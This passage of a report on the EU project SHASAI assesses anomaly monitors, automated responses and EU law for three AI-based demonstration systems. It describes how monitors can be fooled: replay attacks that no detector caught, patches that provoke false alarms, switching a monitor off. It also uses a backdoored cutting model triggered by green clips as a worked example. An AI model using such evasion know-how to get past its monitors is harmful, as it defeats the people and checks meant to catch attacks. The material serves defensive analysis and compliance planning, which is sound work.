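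Results can also change between a simulator and a real plant. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, added simulated attacks to recorded data from a virtual chemical plant and a real test facility with liquid sodium. Each of the 11 detectors could wrongly flag at most 0.1 percent of normal readings. With one decision every 30 seconds, that is about three false alarms a day, compared with 29 at a rate of 1 percent. The table gives the share of altered readings that the best detector of each type flagged:

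| Simulated attack | Statistical, virtual plant | Statistical, real plant | Neural network, virtual plant | Neural network, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Oscillating flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Small changes to operator settings | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

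In a replay attack, the monitor receives old, normal readings while the machine does something else. Every value looks plausible, and none of the detectors detected the attack. Blakely also found that a detector built to spot sudden changes rated a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one, because a frozen reading never changes. A cutting machine would therefore need detectors that measure different things.

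The two plants run different processes, so the simulator may not be the only reason for the gap. The detectors were also trained on data from the period in which Blakely tested them, which may have favoured some types of detector over others. Still, the statistical methods did at least as well as the neural networks on every attack, and SHASAI's partners should include them as a baseline before claiming any improvement from AI.

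Monitors of driving models have mixed results. *Taming Silent Failures*, a 2025 paper, describes one that caught 29 of 31 failures that the perception model did not flag. The paper also reports no false alarms in 100 normal runs, but this shows only that the true rate is probably below 3.6 percent. At a rate near that limit, a vehicle making 60 similar trips a day could still have two false alarms daily.

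Large AI models have done worse as monitors. In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), models that judged a vehicle's planned path wrongly flagged between 18 and 44 of 91 safe plans, and they were too slow to check every plan. *CANMentor* addresses the delay by having a small model in the vehicle decide at once. A large model in the cloud can correct that decision only if its answer arrives in time.

Simple rules need much less computing power. The software in *SENTIL* (2026) checked 60 safety rules on a Raspberry Pi 4 in under 10 milliseconds on average throughout a two-hour drive. This result measures only speed, and the rules still have to cover the right dangers.

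### Stopping, slowing, switching or calling someone

An automated response can do more damage than the attack it is meant to stop. Khandelwal and Shreejith discuss an earlier system that blocks suspicious CAN messages before other components can act on them. They warn that false alarms could make the system drop so many messages that the vehicle loses critical functions.

Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, H the harm that a response would prevent and C the harm that it would do if the alarm were false. The response is worthwhile if:

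p·H > (1 − p)·C

If only 1 percent of alarms are real, H must be more than 99 times C. Briefly pausing a blade to prevent an injury could meet this condition. Making a vehicle brake sharply in traffic might not, because braking for a false alarm could cause an injury.

| Response | Cutting machine | Delivery vehicle | Communication aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nearly always safe, but costs food and time | May cause a rear-end collision or block a crossing | Takes away the user's voice |
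| Slow down | Gives staff time to react, but the cut may still be wrong | Shortens the stopping distance and usually keeps traffic moving | Makes conversation slower and more tiring |
| Switch to a fallback | Cut at fixed positions or send the food for cutting by hand | Use lidar to brake while the operator steers | Use a plain alphabet screen, a push-button switch or a printed board |
| Call a person | Staff are probably nearby | The operator may depend on the link under attack | A carer may be away, and the user may be unable to explain the problem |

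On the cutting machine, the response should depend on the danger. The machine should stop immediately if the blade moves outside its permitted area, but if a cut only looks a few centimetres off, diverting the fillet for inspection is cheaper than stopping.

The vehicle's best first response is usually to slow down, then stop somewhere safe if the problem persists. Calling the operator is too slow if a patch has hidden a pedestrian, because at 15 kilometres an hour the vehicle travels more than 8 metres in the two seconds a person may need to react. If the control link looks suspicious, the vehicle needs a separate way to call for help.

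Automated responses to anomalies need the most restraint in the communication aid. A user's gaze may change because of tiredness or a worsening illness, and an anomaly detector could wrongly flag the change as an attack. The aid could respond by turning off word prediction or disconnecting from the internet while keeping basic speech available. Disconnecting is risky if the user relies on the internet to call for help, so the aid should explain the problem and let the user reverse the decision.

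A chatbot's output filter would be a particularly bad fit for the aid because the words on the screen are the user's own. A filter for offensive language could stop the user from swearing or reporting abuse.

### Attacks on the monitor

Critics can object that a monitor that can stop a product gives attackers another way to stop it. Someone could stick up a patch designed to look suspicious and make a vehicle brake. Attackers could also break into the monitor for its data, which may include camera images or everything a communication aid's user writes. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) found that small changes to messages could both hide attacks and provoke false alarms, although provoking false alarms was harder.

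One safeguard is to have the monitor work on a copy of the data and choose from a short list of responses, with no power to steer the vehicle or move the blade. Khandelwal and Shreejith's detectors receive copies of the CAN messages in a separate part of the chip, and the main software chooses the response. An attacker who took over such a monitor could still raise false alarms or suppress real ones, but could not use it to drive the vehicle.

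A stop that an attacker provokes also matters less if the attacker could cause it more easily, for example by standing in front of the delivery vehicle. The danger is much greater if a single false alarm in a shared cloud service can stop 200 vehicles at once, so a person should approve any response that affects the whole fleet.

Requiring evidence from a second, independent sensor makes false alarms harder to provoke, but it can delay the response to a real attack. The partners could require this evidence only for drastic responses and let a single alarm trigger a mild response, such as slowing down.

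An attacker may instead try to switch the monitor off. Attestation can help show that the monitor is running the approved software, and a regular signal can show that it is still working. If that signal stops, the cutting machine can stop too, but the communication aid should keep working, as it should after a failed attestation check. Its developers should leave out any automatic response that cuts off all speech, so that an attacker cannot trigger one.

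## EU law and the three demonstration systems

EU law is making much of the protection described so far mandatory for manufacturers. The consortium says on CORDIS that SHASAI "aligns with" the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act, the NIS2 Directive and the Cybersecurity Act. These laws mostly bind companies rather than research projects, so this presumably means that SHASAI's tools will help companies comply. The consortium does not specify which tool would help with which duty. It also describes its target as "AI-based high risk systems", but the partners have not published the details needed to determine whether any of the three trial systems is legally high-risk.

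### What each law covers

| Law | What it regulates | Main security demand | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | AI systems, with the strictest duties for high-risk ones | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that suit the risk | December 2027 or August 2028 for high-risk systems |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network | Secure design, security updates, and reports of attacks | September 2026 for reports, December 2027 for the rest |
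| NIS2 Directive | Organisations in important sectors | Control of risks to their own networks, including risks from suppliers | Already in force |
| Cybersecurity Act | Certification schemes | None directly, since most certificates are voluntary | Already in force |

All four laws could be relevant to one cutting machine. Its AI model may fall under the AI Act, and the machine falls under the Cyber Resilience Act if it can connect to a network. NIS2 covers food production and courier services, among other sectors, so a large fish processor may have to consider the security of the machines it buys. The machine's security chip could be certified under a Cybersecurity Act scheme.

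Such a certificate covers the chip but not the model running on it. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the European Commission can make certification compulsory for a few kinds of critical product. The Commission has also proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act, so the certification rules may change before SHASAI ends.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that recognise emotions, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. AI in regulated products, the more likely category for SHASAI's trials, has until 2 August 2028. Older articles about the AI Act often give the previous deadlines of 2026 and 2027.

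### Article 15 and the attacks it names

Article 15 of the AI Act (full text in the European Commission's *Article 15*) sets out the main security duties for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle, and must state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

The systems must also cope as well as possible with errors and faults, for instance through a backup or a fail-safe plan. A system that continues to learn after its sale needs protection against feedback loops. Otherwise, an eye tracker that adapts to its user could misread a glance, learn from the error as if it were correct and read later glances less accurately.

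The article then turns to deliberate attacks and names several kinds. Most of them correspond to something that SHASAI promises:

| Term in Article 15 | Meaning | Related SHASAI promise |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampering with training data | Detection of poisoned data |
| Model poisoning | Tampering with pretrained components used in training | Detection of backdoors in pretrained models |
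| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to make a model fail | Attack test suites and AI firewalls |
| Confidentiality attacks | Probably includes model extraction and inference attacks | Protection of intellectual property, which covers only part of this |
| Model flaws | Not explained further in the article | Possibly the test suites |

Article 15 requires resilience against outsiders who exploit "system vulnerabilities" to change how a system behaves, which probably covers fault injection. A side channel that reveals a model's weights could count as a confidentiality attack. SHASAI's hardware work is therefore relevant to the article, but because it names neither side channels nor fault injection, a manufacturer reading its list of threats could overlook attacks on the chip.

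Providers need measures against the listed attacks only "where appropriate". A company that takes all its own training photos of fish could argue that it needs less protection against data poisoning than one that downloads them. This flexibility is sensible, but it leaves a small manufacturer unsure how much protection is enough, because the article contains no minimum detection rate or list of tests.

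Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, a pedestrian detector that fails in snow has a robustness problem, while one that fails because of a visual patch designed to fool it has a cybersecurity problem. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) makes a similar distinction in the machine-learning literature. Passing a test for either problem is little evidence about the other.

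Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are supposed to fill in the details. Once the EU has published a reference to one in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. In July 2026, standards for the AI Act were still to come, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). Until they arrive, a company has to justify its own choice of tests, and a SHASAI test suite could help with that even without official status.

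### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to connected products whether or not they contain AI. From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer will have to:

- assess the product's cybersecurity risks and use the result in design, production and maintenance;
- check that components from other suppliers do not weaken the product;
- sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings;
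- protect its data, commands and programs against unauthorised access or changes;
- keep a bill of materials for its software and deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

A cutting machine that is likely to run for 15 years needs a support period longer than five years. Each security update must also remain available for at least ten years after its release.

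The maximum fine for breaking the main rules is 15 million euros or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a firm with an annual turnover of 20 million euros, the maximum is three-quarters of that turnover. Authorities must take a firm's size into account, so a fine that large is unlikely for an ordinary mistake.

Products on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from most duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. The reporting duties, which have applied since 11 September 2026, cover these products too.

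Suppose the maker of the fish-cutting machine confirms at noon on a Monday that someone has used green clips to trigger the backdoor in a customer's machine. A backdoor in a model probably counts as a vulnerability, since the Act's definition includes any flaw in the product that an attacker can exploit. The manufacturer would then have to send:

1. an early warning by noon on Tuesday;
2. a fuller notification by noon on Thursday, including anything customers can do to protect themselves;
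3. a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another remedy.

The reports go through a single platform to ENISA and a national response team. For a severe incident, the final report is due within a month of the fuller notification. Micro and small firms cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they must still report. The Act's article on fines applies only from December 2027.

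SHASAI's monitoring tools could help a manufacturer notice such an attack. The 24-hour reporting period begins when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation, so it might never begin for a company with no monitoring. Because better monitoring brings more reporting work, manufacturers have an incentive to monitor less.

### Counting compliance towards Article 15

Some products fall under both the Cyber Resilience Act and Article 15. To avoid two sets of cybersecurity checks, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if:

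1. the product meets the technical requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act;
2. the manufacturer's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet that Act's requirements;
3. the EU declaration of conformity, the manufacturer's formal statement that the product follows the law, shows that it achieves the protection required by Article 15.

The rule saves manufacturers from duplicating paperwork, but the third condition still requires them to do the work on AI security. A company can't scan its ordinary code, ignore the model and claim to have met Article 15. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, adds that the risk assessment should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

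The arrangement does not cover accuracy or robustness, so the manufacturer must separately show that the model performs well enough in normal use and copes with faults. The AI Act's assessment procedure normally applies instead of the Cyber Resilience Act's.

This route is probably of little direct help to SHASAI's three demonstration systems. It applies only to products covered by both the Cyber Resilience Act and Article 15, and each of the three systems is likely to fall outside at least one of them.

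### The cutting machine

AI in a machine is high-risk if the machine needs an outside assessment because of risks to health or safety, and the AI is either a safety component or itself the regulated product. The amending regulation of July 2026 clarified that a safety component is a part that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI used only for automation, efficiency, convenience or quality control does not count as one unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

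The answer for SHASAI's machine therefore depends on its design:

| Design | Is the model a safety component? |
|---|---|
| The model chooses the cut, and a separate circuit keeps the blade inside a safe area | Probably not |
| The model stops the blade when it detects a hand | Yes |
| The model chooses the cut, and nothing else stops the blade from reaching a worker | Probably yes |

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, cites a people-detecting vision system as an example of AI that affects safety. A model that only finds the cutting line on a fillet is much closer to automation. Ruined fish is damage to property, which the definition mentions, but the rule on automation and quality control refers only to health and safety, so a company could reasonably conclude that ruined fish is not enough. The answer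 might change if the model also looks for bones, because a missed bone can injure someone who eats the fish.

The partners have not said publicly whether the model influences the blade's safe area, or whether the law requires an outside assessment for this type of machine. The Commission has released draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The final guidelines may settle some borderline cases.

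Isolation could thus both make the machine safer and reduce the manufacturer's legal duties. This seems fair, since an isolated model can do less harm. But the backdoor in the fish-cutting example, which ruins food without endangering anyone, might then never come under the high-risk rules.

Article 15 will not apply directly to the model, even if it is high-risk. The EU has moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's product list where most of the Act's requirements apply through each product's own sector law. The Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect Article 15 and the AI Act's rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes this as bundling AI and product safety within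 machinery law.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces an older directive. Its own security requirements cover protection against corruption and the safety and reliability of control systems. Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act can help a manufacturer meet these requirements, but the manufacturer has to demonstrate the overlap, because compliance does not count automatically, as it does for Article 15. The Commission has not yet decided whether it will count automatically towards the new AI requirements.

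In August 2026, EUROGIP reported that there were still no harmonised machinery standards for AI. Until there are, manufacturers may use standards for the AI Act, once those exist. For now, SHASAI's partners would do best to document the machine's safety functions carefully and keep the evidence from their attacks on it, since they will probably need both whatever the final requirements are.

### The eye-tracking communication aid

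How EU law treats the communication aid depends heavily on what its manufacturer sells it for. The law defines medical devices partly by their intended purpose, which can include compensating for a disability. A company that markets an eye tracker as a way for people with cerebral palsy to speak may be selling a medical device, but one that sells much the same camera to gamers probably isn't.

CORDIS lists the trial under health, but this does not settle the question. The partners have not published the product's intended purpose or said whether an outside body has to assess it. There are three main possibilities:

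| Type of product | Cyber Resilience Act | Article 15 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device that needs an outside assessment | Does not apply | Applies from 2 August 2028 if the AI is a safety component or is itself the device |
| Medical device that the manufacturer may assess itself | Does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| Ordinary computer accessory | Applies | Probably does not apply |

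The middle row is quite plausible, because manufacturers can assess many low-risk medical devices themselves. A communication aid could then be vital to its user without being high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's test for AI in products concerns health and safety, and losing the ability to speak is not clearly a harm to either. But it can endanger someone who needs to call for help, so the manufacturer has a good reason to apply Article 15's standards voluntarily.

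Extra functions could change how EU law treats the aid. For example, if it also inferred from the user's eyes whether they were sad or angry, it might count as an emotion recognition system. The high-risk duties for such systems begin on 2 December 2027, eight months earlier than those for medical devices.

If the aid is a medical device, the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements for 24-hour reports, a minimum support period and a bill of materials do not apply to it. The Act's stated reason for the exclusion is that medical device law already requires risk management and IT security measures. Manufacturers have also had official guidance on cybersecurity for medical devices since December 2019.

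Different parts of a user's equipment can fall under different laws. If the aid is a medical camera attached to an ordinary tablet, the tablet probably remains under the Cyber Resilience Act even though the camera does not. An attacker could disable the aid by exploiting a flaw in either, so the developers should test the two together. They should also agree in advance who will tell the user about a problem, since the two manufacturers may have different reporting duties.

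### The delivery vehicle

Type approval is an authority's check of a vehicle model before the manufacturer can sell it. For ordinary motor vehicles such as cars and vans, this check includes cybersecurity, so the EU excludes them from the Cyber Resilience Act. The main cybersecurity rules for these vehicles come from UN Regulation 155.

Regulation 155 covers the manufacturer as well as the vehicle. The manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system, a set of procedures for handling risks throughout the vehicle's life. A van with excellent encryption would not pass if its maker had no process for dealing with attacks discovered later. Manufacturers commonly use the ISO/SAE 21434 threat analysis described earlier to prepare the evidence, and an improved risk assessment method from SHASAI would help with this work.

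Delivery vehicles come in many sizes, however, and CORDIS gives only "Tele-operated last mile delivery vehicle". Its legal category matters a great deal:

- A van or similar motor vehicle needs type approval that includes UN Regulation 155, and the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply.
- A light three- or four-wheeled vehicle may fall under a separate type-approval law for two- and three-wheelers and quadricycles. The Cyber Resilience Act added protection against cyberattacks to that law. Its own list of exclusions does not include these vehicles, but the Commission can exclude products whose sector rules protect them at least as well.
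- A small robot that travels on the pavement may need no type approval at all. It would then probably count as machinery, with the same combination of rules as the cutting machine.

To classify the vehicle, an outsider would need to know its weight, top speed and number of wheels, and whether the partners intend it for public roads. If the remote operator's station is a desk with screens and a steering wheel in an office, it may not be part of the approved vehicle. The station could then fall under the Cyber Resilience Act while the vehicle does not, and an attack on the link between them would involve two sets of rules.

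The AI Act treats type-approved vehicles much as it now treats machinery. Article 15 does not apply directly to vehicles, and the EU is to add similar requirements to vehicle law "in due course". Machinery has a deadline of August 2028, but the amending regulation sets none for vehicles. A pedestrian detector that triggers braking is clearly a safety component, yet it could be the last of SHASAI's models to become subject to binding rules on poisoning and evasion attacks. General duties on vehicle cybersecurity would apply in the meantime.

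The amending regulation also sets new rules for testing high-risk AI outside the laboratory. For vehicles and machinery, each member state can decide whether to allow such tests under the AI Act. A state that allows them must adopt a framework and notify the Commission before using it. The company must then agree a test plan with the authorities. SHASAI's partners should find out early whether the country they want to use has such a framework. They will probably also need permission under national traffic law for a remote driver to use a public road.

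### Will the tools arrive in time?

SHASAI ends on 30 April 2029, after nearly all of the relevant duties have begun:

| Duty | Start | Compared with SHASAI's end |
|---|---|---|
| Reports under the Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 | 31 months before |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | 27 months before |
| High-risk AI classified by its use | 2 December 2027 | 17 months before |
| Remaining duties under the Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 | 16 months before |
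| High-risk AI in products, and the AI requirements for machinery | 2 August 2028 | 9 months before |
| Older high-risk AI systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | 15 months after |

The postponement helps SHASAI. When the partners applied in 2024, the duties for AI in products were due to begin in August 2027, about 21 months before the project's eventual end. They are now due to begin about nine months before the project ends. That is still too early for a company that waits for the finished tools, because it has to complete its design, tests and documents before it can sell the product.

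Manufacturers need some tools much earlier than others. A manufacturer who wants to sell a new cutting machine in December 2027 should be assessing its risks now. SHASAI's risk assessment method could still influence the design if a draft were published in early 2027, but not if the manufacturer had to wait for the finished method in 2029. The same timing applies to the checks on third-party components, although manufacturers can already buy or download other tools for ordinary software.

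There is more time to apply tools meant for products already in use. A machine sold in December 2027 normally needs security support until at least December 2032, more than three years after SHASAI ends. Monitoring, attestation and updated attack tests could be useful throughout that period if someone maintains them. Later versions of each product will also need new assessments.

However, manufacturers may have a reason to leave older products unchanged. A company that sold one unit of a high-risk AI system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. The Cyber Resilience Act is stricter because its rules depend on when each individual product reaches the market, but it also exempts older products that the manufacturer does not substantially modify. A company might therefore avoid adding a SHASAI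 tool to an old design if it feared that the change would make the full rules apply. The Commission could reduce this problem by clarifying which security improvements do not count as significant changes.

SHASAI's tools may themselves need an outside assessment. The Cyber Resilience Act requires one for firewalls and intrusion detection systems, which it classes as "important products", so a partner that sells an intrusion detector from December 2027 should expect to need one. It is less clear whether an AI firewall counts, because the Act's category may cover only products that filter network traffic. The partners should settle this before they fix a launch date. Building such a tool into a cutting machine does not by itself mean that the whole machine needs an outside assessment.

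Before that stage, the partners may show a prototype that does not comply at a trade fair if a visible sign makes this clear. They may also release unfinished software for a limited test period under a similar notice. An early version of a tool that analyses bills of materials could qualify, but this exception does not cover safety components, such as software that decides when to stop a blade.

SHASAI could have a wider effect through standards. The first standards for the AI Act need to be ready well before August 2028, when the partners may still be running their trials. The project's final results will probably come too late for those standards, but a well-documented attack suite or a frank report on failed defences could improve later versions. To influence the first versions, the partners would have to share test methods during 2027 without waiting for a complete set of tools.

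### Compliance without security, and the reverse

A company can follow the law carefully and still sell an insecure product. The maker of the fish-cutting machine could write a thorough risk assessment, check its suppliers, list every software component and scan the model with a good backdoor detector that still misses a backdoor. The company would then have no known exploitable vulnerability to fix, and could probably sell the machine lawfully as long as a separate circuit protects the workers.

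The law cannot reasonably require a company to fix a flaw that nobody knows about and that suitable tests did not find. Its duties become more useful once the attack begins, because the manufacturer then has to report the attack and repair the machines.

A smaller competitor might take its own photographs, train a simple model on them and limit the blade with an independent circuit. It might also sign its software updates, and skilled outside testers might fail to break into the machine. But if the company had no bill of materials, had not written up its risk assessment and did not tell customers when support would end, it could not lawfully sell a new connected machine in the EU from December 2027, even if it were much harder to attack than the first company's.

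A company without documents such as a bill of materials may need days to work out which machines contain a newly discovered flaw. SHASAI's tools could reduce the cost of producing these documents, but the partners should report that saving separately from any reduction in successful attacks.
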